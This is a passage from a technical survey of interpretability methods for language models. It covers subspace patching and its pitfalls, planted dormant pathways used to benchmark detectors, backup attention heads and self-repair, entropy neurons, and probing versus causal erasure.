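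Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels in the toy network are artificial. Rotating the hidden layer gives an equivalent network in which $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ carries the signal and the other two directions are disconnected and dormant. Wu and colleagues describe the ambiguity as the difference between computing $x$ and computing $x-x+x$. The network contributes $x$ to the output along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, $-x$ along $(1,-1,0)/\sqrt2$, and $x$ along $h_3$. The first two directions can be described as doing nothing together, or as each having an effect that cancels the other's, like the pair of oversized copies in Casper and colleagues' construction, and the input–output behaviour is the same either way.

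The objection to the GPT-2 evidence is more practical. Patching the position signal in the MLP layer flipped the answer only 4.2% of the time, although the intact model gets 91.6% of the prompts right. Wu and colleagues had seen values around 85% in earlier work with DAS on another model, and they consider 4.2% a failure to find any relevant structure. They also object to measuring a percentage reduction in the logit difference, because it can be large when the model's behaviour barely changes. For example, if an intervention lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, and the wrong name gets the rest, the logit difference halves.

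GPT-2 small starts from a much stronger preference than that, with an average logit difference of about 3.3, or odds of roughly 27 to 1 in favour of the right name. Reducing the logit difference by 46.7% would bring the odds to about 6 to 1. That is a substantial shift, but the model would still be confident in the right answer, so the direction does not control the answer. Makelov and colleagues rightly argue that this is a large effect for one component, since four heads write the position signal and three do most of the reading.

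Wu and colleagues repeated the search and got much the same results, with an interchange accuracy of 70% in the residual stream and 4% among the MLP neurons. Accuracy was 48% at layer 8's attention output and about 0% at the MLP's input and output in every layer. The two groups therefore largely agree that in GPT-2 the position signal arrives through attention and MLP layer 8 has little to do with it.

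(Makelov and colleagues also ran DAS on factual prompts, training each direction on one pair of facts and testing it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues rightly object that such a direction may only make the model return one particular answer, and probably wouldn't generalise.)

Makelov and colleagues show that a direction can change the answer as intended even when the layer containing it plays little part in the behaviour. Their strongest evidence is the random-weight experiment, because it does not depend on the readable-part test. Wu and colleagues show that activity in unread directions is normal and that the readable-part test alone cannot determine whether a direction is genuine. They also show that a stricter measure of success would have given little reason to think the MLP direction was genuine. Neither group rules out that the layer contains two meaningful signals that cancel.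 Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely, because it would have to happen in nearly every MLP layer between two communicating parts.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

The patched activation $(3,2,1)$ never occurs naturally in the toy network. Grant and colleagues call such a departure from natural activations *divergence* and argue that it is often hard to avoid. Suppose a layer's natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$ centred at the origin. Taking the first coordinate from $(r,0)$ and the second from $(0,r)$ gives $(r,r)$, which is outside the disc because it lies $r\sqrt2$ from the origin. Some swap of this kind will leave the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the coordinate axes. Grant and colleagues also found divergence in each of the three common methods they tested, including DAS.

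They call a divergence *harmless* if it stays in the behavioural null space, where it cannot affect the output, and *pernicious* if it activates a pathway that natural inputs do not activate, as happened with the silent ReLU unit in their toy classifier. Patching $h_1$ alone is harmless, while patching along the sum of $h_1$ and $h_2$ is pernicious.

This distinction partly reconciles the two positions, because activity in the null space counts as normal and the objection applies only to patches that turn that activity into a new effect. Activating a dormant direction is a serious problem for someone who wants to know how the model works by itself, but not for someone who only wants to control it. Even a change in the null space can mislead an experimenter who studies individual weights, because it alters the separate products that the matrix adds up, although their sum stays the same.

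To reduce the risk, Grant and colleagues added a penalty to DAS that keeps patched activations close to natural ones with the same intended meaning. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering interchange accuracy. But the penalty applies to harmless and pernicious divergence alike, and they acknowledge that they have no principled way to tell the two apart.

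### Planting hidden pathways to test detectors

In September 2026, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tried to tell them apart by creating cases where they knew the answer. They added hidden pathways to four language models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. Each pathway contains units of the form

$$a(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(u\cdot z(x)-b),$$

where $z(x)$ is the input to a later MLP layer, $u$ is a chosen direction and $b$ is slightly higher than the largest value of $u\cdot z(x)$ on any of the test prompts. The units are therefore silent on all of these prompts, and the model behaves as before. An intervention on an earlier layer can push $u\cdot z$ above $b$ and activate them. If switching the planted units off reverses the answer, the intervention had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

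The tasks were choosing a verb that agrees with its subject and choosing "he" or "she" for nouns such as "king". Liu and Chen compared methods for identifying wrong-mechanism successes across about 1.4 million interventions. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success as more suspicious than a genuine one, so guessing scores 0.5.

The obvious method is to measure how far the patched activation lies from natural ones. On the pronoun task, two such distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, which is worse than guessing, and neither exceeded 0.62 on any task. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, normal-looking change alter the decision, while a genuine success often requires a bigger change. If so, keeping patched activations close to natural ones does not guarantee that the model reaches its answer as it normally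 would.

Their own method instead reruns the model while holding every later MLP neuron within the range it has on natural prompts with the same answer, and measures how much of the model's preference disappears. A harmless change in unread directions leaves the later neurons as they were, so it scores zero. Pathways that push individual neurons outside their usual range scored between 0.82 and 1.00. The method was much less reliable when each neuron stayed within its usual range and only the combination was unusual. On the three larger models, such pathways scored between 0.39 and 0.70. Comparing whole patterns of activity helped in most cases, but not reliably.

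DAS tended to use hidden pathways. When Liu and Chen trained it on the pronoun task in models with the more visible kind of pathway, between 81% and 100% of its successes depended mainly on those pathways. When they barred DAS from the part of the residual stream that contained most of the genuine signal, it still succeeded in roughly 8% to 26% of cases, mostly through the planted units. In GPT-2 small, penalising unnatural activity in later layers during an otherwise unrestricted search reduced the pathways' share of successes from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%.

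These experiments show what an optimiser does when a hidden pathway is available and easy to use. To see whether models have such pathways of their own, Liu and Chen applied their test to the same models without planted units. They counted a success as suspicious if activity outside the natural range supplied more than the model's typical margin between the two answers. At most 0.8% of successes were suspicious under any standard intervention. In Pythia-6.9B, they barred DAS from the direction along which activations vary most and the direction it had learned before, but no others. It succeeded 2,232 times, and none of these successes was suspicious. Qwen2.5-7B was the exception, since 49 of 154 successes on verb agreement and 10 of 71 on pronouns were suspicious under the same restriction. These suspicious successes involved normally active neurons pushed beyond their usual range, and nobody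 knows whether they reflect a mechanism the model doesn't otherwise use.

The low rate supports Wu and colleagues' view that most successes are not spurious. However, the test caught at most 2.6% of the wrong-mechanism successes when every neuron stayed within its range, compared with 80% to 94% in models with the more visible planted pathways. Liu and Chen also intervened only on the residual stream, not on the neurons inside an MLP layer, where nothing downstream reads three quarters of the directions and where Makelov and colleagues expect the problem to be common.

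### When part of a state does more than the whole

In Makelov and colleagues' results, patching one direction among the MLP neurons reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, while patching all of the neurons, which includes that direction, increased it by 8%. In *Whose Effect Is It?* (November 2026), Tanyel and Ayvaz explain in general how a part can have a larger effect than the whole, and ask whether the excess comes from the network or from the method that found the part.

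Let $\Delta$ be the difference between two inputs' activations at some place in the network, and let $w$ be the gradient of the output with respect to those activations. To a first approximation, patching along a direction $d$ of length one changes the output by

$$e(d)=(w\cdot d)(d\cdot\Delta).$$

If we split the space into perpendicular directions, the effects of patching each one add up to $w\cdot\Delta$, the effect of patching all of them. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole space only if the remaining directions have a combined effect of the opposite sign. For the direction in MLP layer 8, the rest of the layer would have to contribute about −55 percentage points, if the approximation is that accurate.

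This negative contribution need not be a separate mechanism in the network. In the toy example, patching along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ moves $h_2$ up by 2, and patching along $(1,-1,0)/\sqrt2$ moves it down by 2. Patching along both leaves $h_2$ at zero, where it always is on natural inputs. The opposing effects appear only because the experimenter split the activation into directions that each move $h_2$.

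The largest effect that any single direction can have on one pair of inputs is

$$\tfrac12\left(w\cdot\Delta+\|w\|\,\|\Delta\|\right),$$

and it comes from the direction halfway between $w$ and $\Delta$. In the toy network, $w=(0,2,1)$ and $\Delta=(4,0,4)$, so patching everything raises the output by 4, but patching the best single direction raises it by about 8.3. The output becomes 9.3, although the input whose values we patched in gives only 5. If $w$ and $\Delta$ are perpendicular, patching everything has no effect, but the halfway direction still does. Tanyel and Ayvaz identify this as the case that Makelov and colleagues described.

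The network determines the range of possible effects, and the training objective determines where DAS ends up in that range. DAS normally uses a cross-entropy loss, which keeps rewarding a higher probability for the target answer even after the patch has matched the effect of replacing the input. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They patched the last state before the output, where replacing the whole state exactly reproduces the effect of replacing the input. Some single direction could clearly exceed that effect in 1,124 combinations of model and task, and DAS exceeded it in 1,096 of them. The median DAS effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times as large as the effect of replacing the input, depending on the model.

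They then started from the same initial directions and changed only the loss, so that it penalised any departure from the real input's effect. The learned direction's effect then differed from the real one by a median of 3.0%. Testing on new names or places would not have exposed the problem, because the excess was not specific to the training examples. In tasks about cities and other entities, the usual version of DAS exceeded the real effect on the test prompts in 223 of the 224 cases where a direction could exceed it.

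The same pattern appeared deeper in six small models. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared DAS with whole-state patching at 18,221 combinations of task, layer and sentence position, and DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489. For 100 pairs of movie reviews given to Qwen2.5-0.5B, replacing the whole state at the verb in layer 10 had on average 9% of the effect of changing the review, while patching a learned direction in that state had on average 86%. However, one of the learned directions hardly moved the answer when the patched-in values came from a positive review. At 4,300 of the combinations, DAS had a significant positive effect but whole-state patching did not, even in combination with another part of the sentence. Most of these DAS effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the input.

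Attention accounts for much of the excess inside the network. A learned direction can make later heads attend more to the patched position, even if the natural difference between the inputs would not. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held all later attention patterns fixed, 58% of the excess disappeared, compared with about 10% of the effect of whole-state patching. They report that changing the objective also removes most of the excess at these deeper sites.

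Makelov and colleagues recommended running searches like DAS in the residual stream, where they found a direction they considered faithful. Tanyel and Ayvaz found inflated effects in experiments run entirely in the residual stream, so following this advice does not prevent them. Makelov and colleagues' residual-stream direction reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole stream. The direction may well carry the position signal, but the extra 17 percentage points are not evidence that it carries the signal more cleanly than the whole stream does.

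## Backup heads and entropy neurons, which look idle under some tests

An ablation test can miss a part that the model uses, either because other parts make up for its loss or because it affects the output by a route that the test blocks. Some attention heads in GPT-2 small are the best-studied example of the first problem. The second problem affects a small group of neurons in the last layer of many language models.

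### Name movers and their backups

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how GPT-2 small completes the kind of two-name sentence that Li and Janson used, where the right answer is the name that has appeared only once. Of the 26 attention heads the paper identified, three in layers 9 and 10 contribute most to the answer. At the end of the sentence, these *name movers* attend mainly to the right name, and they copy whatever name they attend to. When Wang and colleagues passed a name through a name mover's weights and directly to the output, that name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

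Wang and colleagues then ablated all three, replacing their outputs with averages over sentences that contained unrelated names. The logit difference between the right and wrong names fell by only 5%. They searched again for heads that write directly to the output, found others doing the same job, and called the eight strongest *backup name movers*. In the intact model, four of these behave much like name movers, two copy both names about equally, and two mostly copy the repeated name, which is the wrong answer.

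Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much the backup heads compensate when the name movers are ablated. The ablation lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, which reduced the odds from about 13 to 1 to about 10 to 1. The backups' combined direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68, so as a group they were already active before the ablation. Ablating the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. The single ablations had therefore missed much of what these heads do, as they did for the twin units in the max example.

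Gong and colleagues tested whether the backups' response preserved the answer by ablating the name movers while holding the backups at their original outputs. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. The backups' contribution had grown by 1.11, about twice as much, so other parts probably adjust as well.

### Direct and total effects

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, distinguish two ways of measuring what a part does. Let $z$ be the part's normal value, $z'$ its replacement, and $M$ everything else in the network. If $Y$ is the output, then

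$$\text{total effect}=Y(z',M(z'))-Y(z,M(z)),$$

$$\text{direct effect}=Y(z',M(z))-Y(z,M(z)).$$

An ordinary ablation measures a part's total effect, including how later parts react to the change. The direct effect is only what the part itself adds to the output, and it is measured by holding later parts at their original values.

McGrath and colleagues studied a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. For most layers and prompts, they found that the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the layer's own contribution, even though an ablation may also disrupt later layers. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, replaced the output of one whole attention or MLP layer at a time with values from other prompts, and tracked the *logit* of the model's top answer (its score before the softmax). When they ablated an attention layer in the middle of the network, later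 layers restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Two processes contributed to this figure. After some ablations, a later attention layer increased its own support for the answer, which is called the *Hydra effect*. Late MLP layers also normally lower the score of the top answer, which McGrath and colleagues call *erasure*, and they lowered it less once an attention layer had stopped promoting that answer. Attention accounted for more of the compensation for ablations of earlier layers, and reduced erasure accounted for almost all of it by layer 23 of 32.

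Reduced erasure can make a part's total effect smaller than its direct effect, even when no other part takes over its function. Suppose one part adds 1 to a logit and a later part responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the first part also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The first part's direct effect is therefore more than three times its total effect.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) looked for compensation after the loss of a single head, on general text instead of factual prompts. They studied models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families and defined

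$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2-(-0.5)=0.3$. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair on the tokens where their direct effect was largest. But the amount varied so much from token to token that no single percentage describes it. Sometimes the compensation exceeded the head's direct effect, so the model did better without the head.

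### Takeover and rescaling

Some of this compensation is an arithmetic effect of *layer normalisation*, which a transformer applies before computing its output. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean from the final residual stream, then divides by a scale $S$ proportional to the length of the result. A head's output tends to point the same way as the rest of the stream, so ablating the head usually shortens the stream. The new scale $S'$ is then smaller than $S$, so everything left in the stream contributes more to the output.

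For a head in the last layer with nothing after it except the normalisation, Rushing and Nanda derive

$$\Delta\text{logit}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

If a logit is 10, a head's direct effect is 0.5 and the scale shrinks by 2%, then $S/S'\approx1.02$. The first term is 0.2 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. The drop is more than a third smaller than expected, even though no other head or neuron has changed its output.

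This effect also depends on the type of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, the scale shrank on 91% of the selected tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda therefore recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the scale fixed.

They estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. This figure is rough. It covers only the 2% of tokens on which each head had its largest direct effect, and they capped each token's percentage between 0 and 100 because the raw values were too extreme to average.

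Rescaling explains much less of the name-mover case. When Gong and colleagues held the scale fixed, the backups kept about 80% of the growth in their ablation effects. The average growth among the other heads fell to slightly below zero, which made the backups easier to pick out. Most of the backups' response is therefore a change in what these heads do.

That change need not be sudden. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair comes from couplings that already operate in the intact model. They asked four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the preference for the right verdict. Instead of deleting these core neurons, they varied their signal by a dose $\lambda$, where 1 is the intact model, 0 is halfway between the values for a matched true and false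 statement, and −1 is the value for the opposite statement. They then measured the contribution of later neurons and directions to the verdict, which roughly followed a straight line:

$$E(\lambda)=\text{own}+\gamma\lambda.$$

When $\gamma$ is negative, a part contributes more to the right answer as the core signal weakens. If $\text{own}=1$ and $\gamma=-1$, it contributes 0 in the intact model and 1 when $\lambda=0$. The part looks idle because two influences cancel in the intact model, where the experimenter measures it.

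Of 81 later parts, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the results at intermediate doses fairly well ($R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91). In GPT-2 small's name task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed such a line, all with negative slopes. Gong and colleagues found that the backups' response grew as they removed more of the name movers. Both results are evidence against the idea that a backup stays idle until another part fails and then switches on. But a good linear fit does not rule out other smooth curves, and the verdict experiments cover one task and only parts whose weights relate to words for truth or falsity.

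Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the responses that Ahmad and colleagues checked. This is consistent with the 30% estimate, because deleting a head shortens the stream and swapping in a neuron's value from the opposite statement does not necessarily do so.

### Why models would have backups

Wang and colleagues guessed that GPT-2 learned to cope with missing parts because it was trained with dropout. Dropout would make the loss depend on backups, so training would favor them. But McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without any dropout, so dropout is not necessary for it, though it may still have contributed in GPT-2.

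Without dropout, a component needed only when another is ablated gets no gradient from the loss, so training cannot build it for that purpose. McGrath and colleagues suggest that gradient descent might occasionally break a component, creating a "natural dropout" that rewards robustness, but they stress that this is conjecture.

Backup heads seem more likely to persist because they are useful on other inputs. Rushing and Nanda report that the backup name movers sometimes copy names in ordinary text. They propose that several heads can perform the task in response to a signal in the residual stream, and that the first head to do so also signals that the task is done. When they gave the backups the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began to copy names, which is consistent with this proposal. A backup head would then be idle only on a narrow set of prompts, much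 as Guo and colleagues' code head is idle on Wikipedia articles.

Ordinary interactions between layers can also produce compensation as a side effect. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that adjacent layers partly reverse each other's contributions in five of seven model families, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. The later layer adjusts its correction to the strength of the earlier layer's contribution, so removing the earlier layer also removes some of that correction. In OLMo 7B, this pattern was absent 5% of the way through training, had appeared by 21%, and then strengthened despite weight decay.

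The pattern is absent in GPT-2 and the Phi models, so it cannot explain GPT-2's backup heads. Patrawala and colleagues tentatively attribute its absence to the dropout in those architectures. The pattern does show that training without dropout can produce parts that reduce the effect of removing one another, even though no parts are removed during training.

### A circuit without a visible backup

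Not every function appears to have a backup. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) studied how models choose between nouns for living and non-living things. For example, a person fits after "The bridge was inspected by the", while something like a storm fits after "The bridge was flooded by the". They compared the average logits of more than 400 nouns of each kind in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B, and searched for the connections between heads and MLP layers that carry the distinction.

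Punzo and colleagues' main measure is *faithfulness*. To calculate it, they run the model on the "flooded" prompt but set selected connections to their values on the "inspected" prompt. A score of 1 means that this shifts the preference between the two kinds of noun as much as changing the whole prompt does. They selected a circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85 in each model. Removing just the 20 highest-ranked connections from the full model reduced faithfulness to between 0.01 and 0.06. None of the other sets of 20 they tried reduced it below 0.58.

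They then excluded the whole circuit and searched the rest of the network for a replacement. The best one had a faithfulness below 0.0005 in every model. When they excluded only the top 20 connections, the best replacement scored 0.056. GPT-2 small has clear backups for its name movers, but they found none for its animacy circuit in this search.

Two differences between the experiments could explain some of the contrast. The name movers are near the end of their circuit, so the backups still receive the information about which name to copy. In the animacy circuit, one of the most important connections runs from the input to the first MLP layer, and cutting it may deprive every later part, including any backup, of information about the verb. The excluded connections also keep their values from the other prompt, so a backup would have to overcome evidence for the wrong kind of noun. Wang and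 colleagues' averages only removed the name movers' information.

A closer comparison would ablate only the late MLP layers that write the preference to the output. Punzo and colleagues acknowledge that their search could have missed a backup that is spread over many connections or appears only with different data. Their result is good evidence against a compact alternative to the whole circuit, but weaker evidence that no individual part has a backup. Rushing and Nanda noticed informally that heads for some basic functions, such as attending to the previous token, do not seem to have backups.

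### Neurons that change only the confidence

A model's last step multiplies the normalised residual stream by the *unembedding matrix* to produce one logit per token. In GPT-2 small, this matrix turns 768 numbers into 50,257. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found that about a dozen input directions have almost no effect on the logits. The matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly each direction affects the logits, drop sharply to near zero around the 755th. The matrix's shape does not require this, whereas an MLP layer's output matrix has fewer outputs than inputs and so must discard some directions.

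A few neurons in the last MLP layer write almost entirely to these directions. They have unusually large outgoing weights despite weight decay, which led Stolfo and colleagues to suspect that the model needs them. These *entropy neurons* lengthen the residual stream. Layer normalisation then divides the whole stream by a larger scale, which shrinks all the logits and makes the model less confident. (Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens.)

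Consider a residual stream of four numbers and a vocabulary of two tokens. Token A's logit is the first number after normalisation, token B's is the second, and the output ignores the third and fourth. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean, which is zero here, and divides by the standard deviation. The entropy neuron adds $(0,0,4,-4)$ to the stream:

| | Residual stream | Divided by | Logits of A and B | Probability of A |
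|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron active | (3, −3, 4, −4) | 3.54 | 0.85, −0.85 | 84.5% |
| Neuron ablated | (3, −3, 0, 0) | 2.12 | 1.41, −1.41 | 94.4% |
| Neuron ablated, scale held fixed | (3, −3, 0, 0) | 3.54 | 0.85, −0.85 | 84.5% |

Ablating the neuron with the scale held fixed changes nothing, so it has no direct effect. Its total effect is to lower the probability of A by ten percentage points and raise the entropy from 0.22 to 0.43. Token A remains the top answer throughout, so measuring accuracy would not reveal this effect either.

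Stolfo and colleagues made the same comparison in GPT-2 small on 25,600 tokens of web text. They measured how much the loss changed when they set neurons to their mean activation, once with the scale free to change and once with it fixed. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two results did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons, fixing the scale removed much of the effect on the loss, and in some cases nearly all of it. They found entropy neurons in several other models, including Pythia, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B.

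One of the strongest, neuron 2378 in GPT-2 small's last layer, slightly increases the loss when the model is right but prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. Stolfo and colleagues also gave the model passages of 100 tokens repeated twice, so that it could predict the second copy very confidently. Preventing this neuron's activation from rising above its average in the first copy reduced the entropy in the second by up to 70%. Ablating heads that detect repetition lowered the neuron's activation, so the neuron responds to the repetition rather than merely adding a constant.

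Entropy neurons show that training can make use of directions that have little direct effect on the output. A researcher who looked only at the unembedding matrix would probably dismiss both these directions and the neurons that write to them.

### Tests that detect these parts

Measuring both direct and total effects helps experimenters avoid mistaking an active unit for an idle one. The name movers have a large direct effect but a small total effect, because the backup heads compensate when they are removed. Entropy neurons have almost no direct effect, and their influence appears only when the scale can change. An experimenter who fixes the scale in one test to remove the rescaling artefact should therefore let it vary in another. The experimenter should also measure the loss or the entropy as well as the top answer, because shrinking all the logits by the same factor doesn't change their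 order.

Identifying backup heads also requires ablating them together with the heads they back up. Gong and colleagues construct a model in which a backup and an irrelevant part have the same activations, the same gradients and no effect when ablated alone, so no score based on these quantities can distinguish them while the main part is present. Their method therefore measures each head's ablation effect with and without the name movers, and ranks heads by how much the effect grows when the name movers are removed. It ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

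This takes little computation once the experimenter knows which parts to remove first. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage at similar depths, the ranking did worse than chance at finding the backups (40%). They also tested the method on other functions by freezing heads after an ablation and measuring the further damage. The scores agreed with the measured damage in 11 of 12 tests, but weakly, with an average rank correlation of 0.12.

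Even the name circuit probably contains compensation that nobody has mapped. Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the full model and from their 26-head circuit, which should respond alike if the circuit is complete. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads had similar effects on both. But when they searched for the sets that made the two differ most, they found one that left their logit differences 3.09 apart, which is 87% of the intact model's logit difference.

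## Information that can be decoded but is not used

A network can carry information about its input that has no effect on its output. Researchers look for information with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as the tense of a sentence, from the network's activations $h$. The network's weights stay fixed while the probe trains. A linear probe computes $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh+b)$, and its score is its accuracy on new examples.

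A probe's high accuracy shows that some weighted sums of the activations separate the classes. The next layer has its own weights and need not compute those sums. In Makelov and colleagues' toy network, for example, a probe could read the input perfectly from the unit $h_1$, whose outgoing weight is zero.

If the probe sees enough labelled words, it can also memorise that "ran" is a verb without finding anything about parts of speech in the network. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed measuring this with a *control task*, which gives every word a fixed random label that a probe can learn only by memorising. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a probe scores 95% on parts of speech and 90% on random labels, most of its success may come from memorisation.

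### Untrained networks score well too

Selectivity does not show whether the decoded information came from training. Random weights mix up the input but often preserve much of its information. A random square matrix, for example, can almost always be inverted. *SAEBench* (2025) reports that probes reached 94% accuracy on a trained language model's residual stream and 84% on that of a randomly initialised one.

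For some properties, training makes no detectable difference to how well a probe can decode them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares probes for a text's sentiment on BERT, a 2018 language model, with probes on 100 copies of BERT that had random weights. Probes on every layer of the trained model did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies.

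### Training weakens irrelevant features without erasing them

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, controlled which features a task needed. They generated 100,000 images, each showing one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours, with every combination equally common. The shape's position and rotation varied at random. They trained two kinds of image classifier, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to name one of the three features. The other two were unrelated to the right answer, so using them could not help.

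They trained linear probes on the networks' upper layers before and after the networks themselves were trained. In the untrained networks, probes could read all three features well above chance. Colour was the easiest, then shape, then texture, and a probe could read colour perfectly from AlexNet's last convolutional layer. In a second set of images, small copies of one letter formed the outline of a larger letter. Probes on the same layer of an untrained AlexNet identified each letter more than 60% of the time, while guessing would be right 4.3% of the time.

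Training made the target feature easier to decode, unless the probe's accuracy was already perfect. The irrelevant features became harder to decode than in the untrained network, but the probe's accuracy on them stayed above chance. In AlexNet, they were hardest to decode in the layers nearest the output.

A plausible reason that the information is only partly removed is that the training loss penalises irrelevant information only where it disturbs the answer. If later layers read colour, it adds noise to a decision about shape, so training would tend to reduce it. But the loss does not penalise activity along directions that no later layer reads. A network may also need an irrelevant feature at an intermediate step. For example, it may use colour to find a shape's outline, which is visible only where colours differ. Hermann and Lampinen showed that the answer did not depend on colour, but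 they did not ablate anything, so the network may still have used colour in computing the answer.

They also trained small networks on two groups of binary inputs. An easy feature was a simple weighted sum of the first group, while a hard one required a nonlinear combination of the second. Probes could decode the easy feature fairly well even when it did not predict the label, but they could decode the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it. A single input from either group remained decodable about 80% of the time. The unused information in these networks was therefore mostly input that had passed through, and the networks did not compute the hard feature without using it.

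### Tense and number in a task that ignores them

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, asked the same question about language. They trained networks to classify whether one sentence implied a second, contradicted it or did neither. From a standard collection of 392,702 training pairs, they kept only the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense could not help with the task because it never varied. For comparison, they trained the same networks on random samples of equal size from the full collection. They repeated the experiment with pairs whose subjects were all singular and with pairs whose objects were all singular.

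The table gives the probes' accuracy for one type of network. Guessing scores 50%.

| Property | Property varied in training | Property held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

Much of this information was there before training on the task began. The networks started from word vectors that other researchers had already trained on a large amount of text. When Ravichander and colleagues trained on the full collection from random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. The accuracy was still above chance, and it was about the same whether or not tense had varied in training.

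Training puts little pressure on a network to erase information about a property that is constant in the training data. If every training sentence is in the past tense, for example, differences in tense never cause errors. In a second experiment, the irrelevant information did vary. The inputs were strings of letters, the task depended only on the first letter, and half the strings contained a *c* at a random later position. Probes still detected the *c* well above chance. They did worse on networks with smaller hidden layers, even though those networks performed the task equally well, so spare capacity probably helps irrelevant information survive.

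### Erasing a property and watching the output

A more direct test is to erase the information and see whether behaviour changes. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT, a model trained to fill in hidden words. They trained a linear probe with weights $W$ to predict a property, then projected the activations onto the null space of $W$ so that the probe could no longer distinguish the classes. A new probe could usually still decode the property from other directions, so they repeated the procedure until new probes did no better than always choosing the most common class.

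Erasing a property can remove hundreds of BERT's 768 dimensions, which might damage any computation. The control removes the same number of random directions. A property matters only if erasing it does more harm than the random removal. The table shows how often BERT predicted the right word after changes to its last layer. The intact model was right 94% of the time.

| Property erased | Probe accuracy before (most common class) | Directions removed | Word accuracy, property erased | Word accuracy, random directions removed |
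|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could read phrase boundaries well, but erasing that information did no harm. Part of speech clearly mattered. Erasing grammatical relations lowered accuracy by 87 percentage points, the largest drop for any property, but removing 738 random directions as a control lowered it by nearly as much. Elazar and colleagues conclude that the model uses grammatical relations, but the evidence is weak because the drop exceeds the control's by only about five points.

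The phrase-boundary result also depends on the task. That result came from a test in which BERT could see the word it had to predict. With the word hidden, the intact model was right 57.7% of the time. Erasing information about phrase ends lowered this to 56.2%, compared with 57.3% for the random control. Erasing it from a middle layer lowered accuracy more. BERT therefore seems to use phrase boundaries a little, mostly before the last layer.

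The erasing method has its own problems. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) reports that random removal did more harm than this method in two of three cases. That did not happen with either of two more precise erasing methods.

Many experimenters remove only the one direction their probe found, which can make a property the network uses look unused. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a minimal example. Suppose the activations are $(y,y)$ and the probe reads the first number. Setting that number to zero leaves $(0,y)$, and a new probe can read $y$ from the second. If the network also reads the second number, its output does not change, even though the output depends entirely on $y$. The twin units in the max example pose the same problem.

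Jiang found this pattern in small models trained to track a running state, such as whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. In one of them, a probe scored 0.987 before the deletion, and a new probe scored 0.988 after it. In a pretrained model that Jiang fine-tuned on this parity task, deleting the probe's direction lowered accuracy by 0.02%, but erasing every direction that a linear probe could find destroyed almost all of it. If deleting a direction doesn't change accuracy, that is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the property, unless a new probe also fails to find it. Even then, the property may survive in a nonlinear form that linear probes miss.

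### Probes and ablation pick out different units

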